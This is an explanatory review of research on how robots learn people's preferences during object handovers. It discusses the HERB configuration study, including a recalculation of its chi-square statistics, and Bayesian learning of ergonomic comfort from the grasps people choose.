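# Learning what people want from physical interaction in robot handover studies

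## What a handover is and what a robot could learn from one

A handover is the passing of an object from a giver to a receiver, as when a nurse passes a surgeon an instrument or a man on the pavement passes a flyer to someone walking by. Robotics researchers have worked on handovers since at least the 1990s, because a robot that fetches things for people in a home, a hospital or a workshop also has to hand them over. In most of their experiments, the robot is the giver and a person is the receiver.

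*Object Handovers*, a survey by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), divides a handover into two phases. In the pre-handover phase, the two parties communicate, the giver grasps and carries the object, and the receiver reaches for it. The physical handover starts when the receiver first touches the object and lasts until the giver has let go completely. The two parties want the same outcome but have different jobs. The giver has to present the object well, hold it steady and release it safely, while the receiver has to grasp it securely and then use it for the intended task.

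Engineers can program all of this by hand, and they mostly have. Ortenzi and colleagues found that robots usually offered the object at a fixed or pre-planned spot and let go as soon as they sensed a pull. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) argue in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* that a hand-written score is likely to be wrong because it is unclear which measurements add up to a good handover, whereas people can easily judge a handover they have just taken part in. People also differ. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), a human operator steering the robot remotely handed things over differently to different users.

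### From approach to withdrawal

*Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) draws on seven studies, some of pairs of people and some of people with HERB, a two-armed household robot. It describes two processes that run side by side. In the physical process, the parties approach, reach and transfer the object. In the cognitive process, they exchange the information that guides those movements. They have to agree on what (that a handover will happen, and with which object), when, and where, which includes how each of them will hold the object.

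The order of these agreements varies. When a patient asks a care-giver for a glass of water, they agree on the "what" first. They then agree on the "when" by exchanging a look as the care-giver comes near, and on the "where" as their hands move. People passing buckets along a line to a fire follow the rhythm of the work, so they don't need to signal. A person handing out flyers stretches out an arm before the passer-by has agreed to anything. People reach much of this agreement through context, meaning the roles and habits they both know beforehand.

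A robot might bring a bottle of water to someone at a table, holding it close to its body as it approaches. This pose may signal that the robot isn't ready to hand over the bottle. When Strabala and colleagues filmed five pairs of people fetching household objects for each other, the givers carried the objects in both hands 66% of the time, although none was heavy. The researchers inferred from the video that this was a way of showing "not yet".

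In the next stage, signalling, the person looks up and the robot turns and extends its arm. Between two people, a good deal of the signalling happens before either one moves an arm. In another study, 27 pairs of people put away groceries and packed a picnic basket. The researchers trained a classifier to use gaze, body orientation and what people were holding to predict when someone was about to reach out. It predicted 82% of the reaching actions in recordings kept aside for testing. Both people attending to the same thing was a more useful cue than eye contact. Some givers began to reach from as far as 3.5 metres away.

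Then the person's hand touches the bottle. Controzzi, Singh and colleagues found in *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* (2018) that human givers start to loosen their grip at about this instant, and loosen it faster when the receiver reaches faster. Giver and receiver both hold the bottle briefly while its weight passes from one to the other. In *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers*, Medina, Duvallet and colleagues describe this as the giver's share of the load falling from 1 to 0. Earlier studies they cite found that the shift takes 300 to 500 milliseconds between people. In their own recordings, the giver's hand sank a little during the shift and the receiver's rose.

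The robot now has to decide when to open its fingers. If it lets go too early, the bottle falls, and if it lets go too late, the person has to tug. One common rule is to release once the force reading changes by more than a set amount, and another is to release once the load on the robot drops. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, show why such rules fail. A hand that bumps the object from underneath pushes it upwards, so a force sensor in the robot's wrist gives the same reading as it would at the start of a lift. Their robot moves the object slightly up and down and measures the resistance. A firm grasp resists in both directions, while an accidental touch resists in only one. The robot lets go when its model predicts, with 99% confidence, that the person could carry half the weight and could also push with half a newton in either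 direction. In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, 97.5% of handovers succeeded, a rate more than 30% higher than with either common rule.

The handover ends with withdrawal, when the receiver usually draws the object away and the giver takes this as the sign to retract the arm. The receiver starts using the object only after that. Ortenzi and colleagues argue that experiments should include this use, since someone who has to turn a screwdriver round before using it did not get a good handover. Very few of the experiments they surveyed included it.

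### Grip, load and stiffness

A full 1.5-litre bottle of water weighs about 15 newtons (N). Load force is the share of that weight one party carries, plus any pull, and it acts along the sides of the bottle. Grip force is how hard the fingers squeeze, and it acts at right angles to the sides. Endo, Pegman and colleagues explain in *Haptics in Between-Person Object Transfer* (2012) that grip force multiplied by the coefficient of friction has to exceed load force by a small margin, or the object slips.

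If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, the robot needs a total grip force of 30 N across all its fingers, plus the margin, to hold the bottle alone. The person then takes hold and begins to lift.

| Person carries | Robot's load force | Robot's share of the load | Least grip the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 15 N | 1.0 | 30 N |
| 3 N | 12 N | 0.8 | 24 N |
| 7.5 N | 7.5 N | 0.5 | 15 N |
| 12 N | 3 N | 0.2 | 6 N |
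| 15 N | 0 N | 0 | 0 N |

The figures are realistic in size. *Grip-force modulation in human-to-human object handovers* (Döhring, Müller and Joch, 2020) reports a measured grip force of about 40 N on a 1.8 kg object, which weighs nearly 18 N.

The release threshold is the force the receiver must apply before the robot lets go. Kupcsik and colleagues initially set their robot to keep its fingers still until the person carried half the bottle's weight, or 7.5 N in this example. At that setting, a 3 N nudge would not move the fingers. If the threshold were above 15 N, the person would have to support the bottle's full weight and also pull on it.

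Stiffness is how strongly the robot's arm resists a push away from its planned position; a compliant arm has low stiffness. Leaving aside inertia and damping, the resisting force is the stiffness times the distance moved. Kupcsik and colleagues began with 275 N per metre for horizontal movement and 450 N per metre for vertical movement, where the arm supports the bottle's weight. Someone who pushes the bottle 2 cm sideways meets 5.5 N of resistance, and someone who lifts it 2 cm meets 9 N. At 2,000 N per metre, moving it the same distance would take 40 N.

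The arm's stiffness also affects when the robot releases the bottle. To apply 7.5 N to an arm with a stiffness of 450 N per metre, the person has to raise the bottle by about 1.7 cm. At half that stiffness, the lift is 3.3 cm. A softer arm is gentler in a collision, but the person has to lift further before the fingers open, so it makes sense to tune the stiffness and the release force together.

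### The robot's choices

Before contact, the choices are mostly about space. The robot picks an object transfer point, the place where the object changes hands, which sets the height and distance from the person. Two people tend to meet roughly midway, according to Ortenzi and colleagues. The pairs that Strabala and colleagues filmed transferred everything below the receiver's neck and mostly above the waist. The robot also picks an orientation. The human givers turned a newspaper, book, cup or pot for the receiver's convenience in 30% of the handovers of those four objects, for example so that the cup's handle faced the receiver. The handover configuration consists of the object's position and orientation and the robot's grasp, arm posture and distance at the moment of transfer.

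The robot must also choose how fast to move its arm and when to offer the object. After contact, stiffness and the release threshold matter most. A learning method can treat any of these as a number to adjust, and Kupcsik and colleagues adjusted seven numbers at once.

### Four things that go by the name of preference

What people say they like, whether in a rating, a comparison, an example or a questionnaire, is a stated preference. What they do, such as taking the bottle by its neck, suggests a revealed preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes known weaknesses of both. People may not report what they really want, and the wording of a question can sway them. Choices reveal preferences only as far as people choose well, and people have limited time and knowledge. They can also judge the same thing differently when they see it alone and when they see it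 next to an alternative. Words and choices also don't carry the same information. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang had an AI model predict people's choices between lotteries. It was right 74% of the time when it used their earlier choices and 71% when it used their written instructions.

Handovers make it harder to learn what people want because the robot's hold on the object limits how a person can take it. The options that remain make up the feasible set. If the robot grips a bottle round the middle and holds it far away, the person may be able to reach only the neck. Taking it by the neck then reveals very little about what the person likes.

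Physical ease, or how little the person has to reach, bend or twist, is also a separate consideration. Researchers can calculate it from a model of the human body without asking anyone. Speed is another consideration, and researchers measure it by timing the joint task. It is closely related to fluency, which is how well the two parties' actions fit together. Researchers measure fluency by idle time and overlapping activity, or by asking the participants.

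These four can conflict. In one of the HERB experiments, people leaned towards configurations learned from human examples over ones that a planner had computed for ease of taking, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Yet they had to step forward, bend or fully stretch more often to take objects in the learned configurations. Ortenzi and colleagues also cite evidence that a robot that takes the initiative can speed up the work but leave its user less satisfied. Readers therefore learn little from a study that reports "the preferred handover" without specifying which of the four it measured.

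### Latent reward, proxies and evidence

Researchers can model a person's preferences by giving each possible handover a score for how much the person wants it. They call this score a latent reward because the robot cannot observe it and has to estimate it from what the person says or does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general method for making the estimate. It treats each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people are more likely to pick an option the higher its reward. Someone who prefers one handover to another has chosen from two options. Someone who demonstrates a handover has chosen from all those they could have demonstrated, and someone who pushes the robot's arm aside has chosen from all the pushes they could have given. The robot then infers the rewards that make the observed choices likely.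 Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn a reward from human comparisons and use it in training.

Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody has written down the set of options people choose from, a robot may assume the wrong set and misjudge the reward. If a person takes a bottle by the neck because little else of it is within reach, a robot that overlooks this will conclude that the person likes taking bottles by the neck.

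A proxy is a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of what the person wants, such as reaction time or the angle of a joint. Similarly, the release threshold uses an upward force of 7.5 N as a sign that the person has a secure hold. The two usually occur together, but the bump from below can produce that force when the person doesn't have a secure hold. An estimated reward can also become a proxy. If the robot is supposed to reduce strain on people's shoulders, but people give high ratings to handovers that look human, the robot will learn what earns high ratings and not what reduces strain.

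The evidence itself comes in several forms:

- People set up examples of good and bad handovers, by posing the robot or a simulation of it.
- People rate a handover after taking part in it, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10.
- People compare two handovers and say which was better, which Kupcsik and colleagues consider easier to answer than a rating but less informative.
- People take the object in one way out of several, and the robot treats the grasp as a choice.
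- Sensors pick up bodily signals such as reaction time, posture, muscle activity or heart rate, from which researchers infer comfort or strain.
- Researchers record people handing things to each other, as in *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (2023), although *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* found only four studies that had recorded grip force.

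## Asking people to show good and bad handovers

The most direct way to find out how people want a robot to hand them things is to let them pose the robot. In *Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations* (2011), Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues tried this with HERB, the two-armed household robot. They tested whether receivers preferred handover configurations learned from people's examples to ones a planner had computed from a model of the human body. Ten people made the examples on a screen. In a second experiment, ten people took real objects from the robot.

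### Posing the robot on a screen

The people who made the examples first stood in front of HERB and looked at the five objects: a bottle, a mug, a notebook, a plate and a shaker. They then used eight sliders to pose a simulated HERB. Six sliders set the object's position and rotation, one set the robot's distance from the receiver, and one set its grasp. The object moved in steps of 10 cm and turned in steps of 45 degrees. The software chose the arm posture, but people could switch to another if their slider settings allowed one. Each person submitted four good and four bad configurations for every object, which gave the researchers 40 good and 40 bad examples per object.

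The good examples were much alike, which suggests that the ten people had a similar idea of a good handover. These examples tended to show the object in its default orientation, the way people usually see it in daily life. The plate was level, as if it had food on it, in 85% of the good examples for that object and only 20% of the bad ones.

The researchers also checked whether a simulated person, 162 cm tall, could take the object without moving from the spot. For every object, this was possible in more of the good examples than the bad ones, so people evidently had some sense of reach. But the share of good examples that passed was 93% for the plate, 83% for the bottle, 63% for the mug, 53% for the notebook and only 40% for the shaker.

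### Two ways to choose a configuration

The learning method gives every possible configuration a score:

score = average similarity to the good examples ÷ average similarity to the bad examples

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of three parts: the object's position and rotation, the robot's distance, and the grasp. The first two parts fall gradually as the configurations differ more. The grasp part is 1 if the grasps are identical and 0 otherwise. If a configuration scores 0.8 for the object, 0.9 for distance and 1 for the grasp, its similarity to an example is 0.9. Even a slightly different grasp would lower that to 0.57.

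HERB uses the available configuration with the highest score. Because the score is a ratio, a configuration that is less like the good examples can score higher if it is also less like the bad ones. For example, a configuration with average similarities of 0.8 to the good examples and 0.6 to the bad ones scores 1.33, while one with 0.6 and 0.4 scores 1.5. The formula doesn't include the receiver's body, so reach affects the result only as far as people considered it when they made their examples.

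The rival planner tries out positions and rotations of the object and chooses the one that gives a simulated person the most ways to take it. It then picks the robot's grasp and distance that leave the most arm postures available, and finally the posture furthest from the limits of the robot's joints. The count of ways to take the object doesn't factor in comfort, so ten awkward ways count for more than five easy ones. It also doesn't account for the robot's fingers covering part of the object, because it depends only on the object's position and rotation.

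### Choosing between pictures

The people who had made the examples also clicked on the configuration they preferred in each of 61 pairs of pictures. For every object, nine pairs compared the two extremes of one setting while the other settings stayed the same. The remaining 16 pairs varied several settings at once or compared an extreme with a default value.

| Preferred option | Judgements | Share choosing it | Chi-square in the paper | Chi-square recalculated |
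|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object high, not low | 50 | 86% | 25.92 | 25.92 |
| Object to the left, not the right | 50 | 90% | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| Object near, not far | 50 | 74% | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| Default orientation | 190 | 84% | 730.00 | 88.9 |
| Extended robot arm | 40 | 92% | 25.12 | 28.9 |
| Elbow, wrist and object in order along the z axis | 120 | 72% | 152.08 | 22.5 |
| Arm posture that a human arm could match | 170 | 76% | 442.88 | 45.6 |

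Three of the published chi-square values are impossible. The statistic measures how far the choices depart from an even split. To calculate it, you square the difference between the actual and expected number of choices for each option, divide by the expected number, and add the two results. The total can't exceed the number of judgements, even if everyone chooses the same option. The paper gives 730 for default orientation, where the limit is 190.

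The researchers appear to have mistakenly used 25 as the expected number in every row, which is right only when there are 50 judgements. For example, people chose the default orientation 160 times and the alternative 30 times. With 25 as the expected number, the sum is 729 + 1 = 730, which is the published figure. With the correct number, 95, the sum is 88.9. Using 25 also reproduces the other published values.

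The corrected values are still highly significant, but they assume that all the judgements were independent, and the same ten people made all of them. The percentages are safer evidence, and those for the object's height, side, distance and orientation are easy to interpret. The preference for an extended arm is harder to interpret because no slider controlled arm extension. The researchers picked four pairs in which it happened to differ by at least 20%, and other things could also differ in those pairs. They also say that they defined the arm measures to capture preferences they had seen, so we should expect the measures to fit.

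### Taking the objects from HERB

For the physical test, the researchers computed one learned and one planned configuration for each object. HERB took the object from an experimenter, turned round, drove up to the participant and said "Please take the object". It let go when it sensed a pull. Each of the ten participants received every object twice, once in each configuration, in random order. They then answered four questions comparing the two deliveries.

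Participants preferred the learned configuration in 62% of the 50 comparisons (p=.09). They found it more natural-looking in 64% (p=.05), more appropriate in 62% (p=.09) and easier to take in 54% (p=.57). A p-value of .09 means a split at least as uneven as 62% to 38% would occur about 9% of the time if people had no preference. Only naturalness reaches the usual 5% threshold, and only just. The chi-square values are correct for 50 judgements, but they again treat repeated answers from ten people as independent. The experimenter had also read out the questions beforehand and told participants to watch the robot's arm posture, which may have made them pay more attention to how natural it looked.

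The researchers then used the videos to count how often participants bent forward, stepped forward or took the object with a fully stretched arm. These movements are a proxy for difficulty in reaching. They counted 36 with the learned configurations and 28 with the planned ones.

| Object | Preferred the learned configuration | Found it easier to take | Movements, learned | Movements, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
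| Bottle | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Mug | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Notebook | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Plate | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Shaker | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 19 | 13 |
| All | 31 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 36 | 28 |

Cakmak and colleagues conclude that people prefer learned configurations but can reach planned ones more easily. The evidence that planned configurations are easier to reach is thin. The paper reports no test of the difference between 36 and 28, and a simple test against an even split gives p=.32. The shaker accounts for six of the eight extra movements, and some participants said they could hardly tell its two configurations apart.

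The gap also varies by object. For the mug, the plate and the notebook, most people preferred the configuration that caused fewer of these movements. The bottle and the shaker were the only exceptions. The bottle is the clearest case of people liking a handover that was harder to reach. Seven of ten preferred the learned configuration, although it caused six movements and the planned one caused only two.

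The planner wrongly predicted how people would take the mug. It offered the mug upside down with the handle towards the person, because the simulated person could grasp it comfortably that way and carry it off upside down. Some participants instead twisted their hands to turn the mug upright as they took it. In *R2HandoverSim* (2026), a benchmark for robot-to-human handovers, real receivers similarly turned their wrists and changed their angle of approach to suit the object, while the static simulated receiver did not. Giving people more feasible ways to take a mug is of little use if they don't want to take it in any of those ways. Six participants said the learned configuration put the handle where they expected it.

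The people making examples seem to have misjudged how easily someone could reach the notebook. In half of their good examples, the notebook lay flat and readable, but the simulated person could take it in only 53% of them. Six of the ten participants preferred the planned configuration, and one of them said she didn't have to stretch out her hand as much.

Height also affected the counts. Participants averaged 175.5 cm, more than 13 cm taller than the planner's simulated person. One participant, who was 192 cm tall, bent for all ten handovers (five objects in two configurations) and so accounted for ten of the 32 bends the researchers counted. This person bent equally often for both methods, so these bends show that neither method suited someone that tall, but not which was better. These participants were able to bend, but receivers with restricted movement may not be able to.

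### Why reach may be missing from the examples

The people who made the examples never took the objects themselves. They could see on the screen whether a plate was level or an arm looked awkward, but they couldn't feel how far they would have to stretch. A method that learns comfort from the grasp a person chooses avoids this problem, since the person is physically taking the object.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that when a feature varies a lot across a person's examples, the person may not care about it, or may care but not have attended to it while making them. The examples alone don't show which is true. Their method flags features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them, and the robot then names the feature and asks for new examples.

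They tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug. The robot already had some examples that neglected one of four aims, such as keeping away from a laptop, and participants added three more examples. When the robot named the neglected aim, the additions improved the reward it learned by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The additions made it worse by 0.018 when participants had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had only watched the robot perform the task badly. All participants had heard the four aims at the start and again before each round, so knowing the aims wasn't enough to make them demonstrate the neglected one.

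Reach in the HERB examples fits this pattern. The simulated person could take the shaker in 40% of its good examples and the notebook in 53%, both close to an even split. But people chose the nearer object in 74% of the relevant picture pairs, so they cared about distance when a picture drew attention to it. A robot using the method of Merker and colleagues might have asked them to pose the shaker again with the receiver's reach in mind.

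Judgements made on a screen can still be useful. *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods* describes a pilot study in which a robot fetched an object and approached people from different directions. People's preferences agreed moderately to highly between live and videotaped trials. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reviews more mixed results. In one experiment, people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one, while in another, trust and engagement did not differ significantly. People can judge the direction of approach by eye, so their preferences about it probably transfer from a screen to a real robot better than their preferences about reach do.

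Pictures of HERB's extended arm only partly predicted how people responded to the real robot. In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs* (2011), the same team asked 50 people online what a pictured robot was doing with a drink. The arm was fully extended in all four poses that people mostly labelled as handing over. But when 24 people took bottles from the real HERB, the pose with the extended arm didn't significantly shorten the wait for the person or the robot. The researchers point out that these people already knew the robot was bringing them a drink. The pose did still signal a handover, and when HERB drove up with its arm already extended, nine people tried to take the bottle too early.

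### Whether the bad examples and the learning were needed

The bad examples may not have influenced the physical test. Strabala and colleagues, who include four of the five original researchers, later described the learned configurations as the median of each setting across the good examples. That would mean the bad examples weren't used, so the test can't show whether they help. The later account also differs slightly in its numbers, with five good and five bad examples per object instead of four, and 27 movements with the planned configurations instead of 28.

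Newer evidence suggests that bad examples are valuable. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three models that score videos of robots at work and were trained mainly on successes. When comparing two attempts at a task, the models agreed with people's rankings 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing an object, but only 52% to 62% of the time for tool use. Guessing would give 50%. Showing one of the models real failures, with scores marking where each attempt went wrong, raised its accuracy by about 10% on the hardest tasks. Written descriptions of the failures barely helped.

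Tian and colleagues consider failures most informative when they look like successes at first. HERB's bad examples were often obvious, such as a tilted plate. A bottle that looks fine but makes the receiver step forward would have been more useful. People are unlikely to notice that problem until they try to take the bottle.

A median also works only if people agree on one answer, because when their answers form separate clusters, the median can be a pose that nobody chose. In *An Evaluation of Robot-to-Human Handover Configurations for Commercial Robots* (2019), Rasch, Wachsmuth and König had people teach a robot proper and improper poses for different objects and situations. The proper poses fell into three clusters that differed mainly in the rotation of the forearm, and the right height depended on external factors.

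A simple rule may orient objects as well as learning from people does. In *Optimizing Robot-to-Human Object Handovers using Vision-based Affordance Information*, Lehotský, Christensen and Chrysostomou (2023) recorded eight people handing over 12 objects and computed an average orientation for each object. They compared these with a rule that turns handles towards the receiver and keeps containers upright. Six people tried both and rated them equally natural, appropriate and comfortable to grasp, but four of the six preferred the rule overall. The researchers suspect that this had to do with how the robot's arm moved to reach the learned orientations, since participants rated the final orientations the same.

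## Inferring comfort from how people take the object

A robot can learn what a person finds comfortable from how they take an object, without asking for examples or ratings. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues (2018) have the robot use each handover to learn the person's preferences from how they grasp the object.

The team, like other researchers, had previously written a comfort formula by hand. They doubted it was right even for the average person, and they expected people to differ, for example in which arm muscles are stronger. They therefore kept the general form of such a formula and had the robot estimate the numbers in it.

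### The cost of a posture

The method gives each arm posture a comfort cost, which is a latent reward with the sign reversed: the lower the cost, the more comfortable the posture. It assumes that each person has one neutral posture that is more comfortable than any other. The cost rises with the square of each joint's distance from neutral:

cost = the sum, over all joints, of weight × (joint angle − neutral angle)²

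The weight represents how much the person minds moving that joint. Suppose the shoulder has a weight of 1 and the elbow a weight of 2. Turning the shoulder 1 radian (about 57 degrees) away from neutral adds 1 to the discomfort score, and bending the elbow by the same amount adds 2. Turning the shoulder twice as far adds 4. A model of the human arm with seven joints has seven neutral angles and seven weights, so the robot may have to estimate 14 numbers.

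The formula uses only joint angles, so taking a full pan gets the same score as taking an empty cup in the same posture, and the fiftieth handover of the day gets the same score as the first. Real comfort varies more than this. *PrioriTouch* (2025), for instance, presents a method for care robots that touch people while bathing them, and it treats contact preferences as changing with posture, clothing and fatigue.

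### What a single grasp can teach

To find the feasible set, the software lists the places and angles at which a hand could grasp the object as the robot holds it. It then calculates the arm postures that would put the hand there. One handle can appear in the set several times, because a person can often reach it with the elbow high or low.

Bestick and colleagues assume that people usually choose a comfortable posture but not always the best one. The probability of a choice falls exponentially as its cost rises:

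probability of a posture = e^(−its cost) ÷ the sum of e^(−cost) over the whole feasible set

If two grasps have costs of 1 and 2, the person takes the lower-cost one with probability e^(−1) ÷ (e^(−1) + e^(−2)) = 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.14), or 0.73. Only the difference between the costs matters, so grasps with costs of 11 and 12 would give the same result. The person's choice therefore doesn't show whether both grasps were easy or both were awkward.

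High weights are also ambiguous, since they can mean that someone strongly dislikes leaving the neutral posture or just that they choose very consistently. If every weight doubles, the costs become 2 and 4, and the probability of the lower-cost grasp rises to 0.88.

The robot starts with many candidate settings for the neutral angles and weights. After each handover, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate had assigned to the observed grasp, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

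Suppose the robot is holding out a pair of handlebars and has only two candidate cost functions, each with a probability of 1/2. One assigns a cost of 1 to the left handle and 2 to the right, and the other reverses these values. The person takes the left handle.

| What the person could take | Chance of taking the left handle if it is easier | Chance of taking the left handle if the right is easier | Robot's new probability that the left is easier |
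|---|---|---|---|
| Either handle | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Only the left handle | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The left handle, or a grasp that costs 6 in both cases | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Three left-handle grasps in a row would raise the probability to 0.95 if both handles were available. The robot learns nothing when only one handle is available, because that grasp was certain under both candidates. Adding an option hardly helps if it is so awkward that almost nobody would take it.

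### Comfortable offers and informative offers

The robot chooses how to hold the object, and that choice affects what it can learn from how the person takes it. Bestick and colleagues compare two ways of choosing. A passive robot presents the object in the way it expects to be most comfortable for the person, given what it has learned so far, and any further learning is a side effect. An active robot presents the object in the way from which it expects to learn the most.

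To do this, the active robot predicts, for each possible offer, which grasp each candidate would lead to and how much that grasp would reduce its uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely candidates and 0 for a known answer. Offering both handles in the example above would remove 0.16 bits. If the handles cost 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 2, the same offer would remove 0.72 bits, so the robot looks for offers where a wrong choice would be very uncomfortable.

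A passive robot can get stuck offering the same object. Suppose it could also offer a bicycle lock with a single grip that has a cost of 0.8 under both candidates. The handlebars have an expected cost of 1, so the robot offers the lock, learns nothing and offers the lock again. The person is comfortable throughout, but if they later need the handlebars, the robot still won't have learned which handle to turn towards them.

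An ideal robot would weigh comfort now against better handovers later. Bestick and colleagues considered that calculation too demanding to carry out.

### Tests on simulated arms

The researchers first simulated a two-joint arm that moved in a plane. In each of 50 runs, they gave the simulated person either a random neutral posture or random joint weights, which the robot had to estimate. The robot made up to five offers from a menu of eight, selecting them actively, passively or at random. The researchers compared its estimates with the true values and tested its predictions on 300 new objects.

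The active method learned faster on every measure of accuracy. The passive method reached a decent estimate of the neutral posture but failed to learn the joint weights, even after repeated handovers. This is probably because a robot that keeps offering comfortable postures gets little evidence about the weights. In the cost formula, each weight multiplies a squared distance from the neutral posture, so it has little effect near that posture. For a joint 0.1 radians from neutral, raising the weight from 1 to 2 adds only 0.01 to the cost, while at 1 radian it adds 1.

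The active method made the simulated person less comfortable, especially after several handovers. By then the passive method had usually found comfortable offers, while the active method was still selecting informative ones. The active method favoured objects that left the person a choice between widely separated groups of postures, since that choice rules out more candidates.

The next simulation used a seven-joint arm and models of two real objects, a pair of bicycle handlebars and a U-shaped bicycle lock. The handlebars have two grips far apart, while the postures for taking the lock are close together. Active learning was again faster over up to ten handovers. When the passive robot tried to learn the joint weights, it predicted new grasps worse than before training.

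The simulated people's comfort costs followed exactly the formula the robot assumed. These results therefore indicate how fast the method learns if that formula is right, but not whether real people follow it.

### Five people, handlebars and a lock

Five people aged 20 to 28 then took real handlebars and a real lock from a robot. The researchers fitted rubber grips that left two places to hold each object, and the robot could present each object in four poses. Each participant did five handovers with the active method, then five with the passive method, and finally 16 test handovers, with each object in eight poses.

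The actively trained model predicted the test grasps better after one or two training handovers, but with more handovers the two models were about equal. The paper reports the likelihood of the observed grasps under each model but not how many grasps each predicted correctly, so it is hard to judge how useful the predictions would be in practice.

The robot offered only the handlebars in the active method and only the lock in the passive method, so participants who compared the two methods were also comparing two objects.

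| Question | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the program (mean rating) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Robot was helpful (mean rating) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Task was physically easy (mean rating) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Robot's way of handing over made the task easier (mean rating) | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Would choose this program | 20% | 80% |

The 80% is four people out of five. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. Active training always came first, so participants had more practice with the robot when they used the passive program. Bestick and colleagues attribute the preference to comfort, yet participants rated the two programs as equally easy physically. They may have preferred the passive program because they liked the lock, because it came second, or for some other reason. *PrioriTouch* also warns that people's stated preferences can differ from the comfort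 they feel during real contact, so a questionnaire alone couldn't show whether comfort explained the preference.

A more basic problem is that the robot never observed anyone's arm posture. The researchers couldn't measure posture accurately in real time, so they recorded only which grip the person took. They then filled in the most likely posture for that grip, according to a model they had specified beforehand. Someone who took a handle with a raised elbow produced the same data as someone who used the same grip with the elbow down. Part of the evidence about each person's comfort therefore came from the researchers' own assumptions, which the robot was supposed to replace with evidence from that person.

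This also makes the learned postures hard to interpret. Passive training produced only two distinct neutral postures for the five people, because many of them took the lock in the same way. Active training produced four. The participants may have differed more than the passive result suggests, since the lock gave them little opportunity to show it. But the four postures from active training may not reflect real differences, because people choose somewhat inconsistently and nobody measured which postures they found most comfortable.

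The final test measured only prediction. The robot did not then hand over objects in the ways the trained models rated most comfortable, so the study doesn't show whether the learning improved later handovers. Researchers could check this by having people compare such handovers with standard ones, or by measuring bodily signs of strain.

### When the list of options is wrong

The exponential rule derives from Luce's choice axiom, a principle in mathematical psychology for choices among distinct options. It can predict choices poorly when some options are nearly the same. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right. The rule counts each path as a separate option, so it predicted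 that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

Arm postures pose the same problem. Suppose a person can reach the left handle in one posture and the right handle in three, all equally comfortable. The rule predicts that they will take the left handle 25% of the time. If they actually take each handle half the time, and use the three right-hand postures equally often, the robot will infer that the left handle's cost is about 1.1 lower. That is more than the difference between the handles in the earlier example. The error also depends on how finely the programmer divides the possible grasps, which has nothing to do with the person.

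Bobu and colleagues propose lowering the probability of an option when many similar options surround it. Their model predicted that 47.5% would go left, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41%.

A robot may also count options that the person doesn't have, such as a right handle that is just out of reach. After five left-handle grasps in a row, it will then assign a 99% probability to the left handle being easier, when the probability should still be 50%.

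*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) tested such mistakes in simulated grid worlds, where a robot watched a route and inferred how much the person wanted to avoid lava. The typical mistake did no harm, because the robot still planned an equally good route. The worst results came when the robot's list of the person's options included the best route, which the person could not take, and left out routes the person could take. In extreme cases, a robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants, because it treats every better option on its list as one the person rejected.

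Some mistakes are easy to detect. If someone takes the object in a way the robot had listed as impossible, the list must be wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then return to a safe default.

### When the robot steers the choice

Even when its list is correct, the robot affects what people choose. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a 2016 experiment in which her team used this influence on purpose. Participants took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal location. The team assumed that people take the object in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it down. The robot was meant to hold the object so that the comfortable grasp would also work at the goal.

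Suppose the object is a mug that has to go on a shelf, with these costs:

| Grasp | Cost when taking the mug | Cost at the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the handle | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| By the body | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If both grasps are available, the exponential rule predicts that the person will take the handle 73% of the time, for an average total cost of 5.2. If the robot covers the handle with its own fingers, the person has to take the body. The total cost falls to 3, which is better for the person, but their grasp is no longer evidence of what they like because they had no other option.

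The 2018 method allows for this as long as the feasible set is right, because it compares the chosen grasp only with the others that the robot's offer allowed. But it can't recover the information lost when the robot narrowed the choice. In slides from 2016, *Individualised Human Models for Cyberphysical Interactions*, Bajcsy lists several rules for choosing an offer. Two of them keep the most comfortable grasp available, one with as many other options as possible and the other with as few as possible. If the robot is wrong about which grasp is most comfortable, offering few options could prevent it from finding out.

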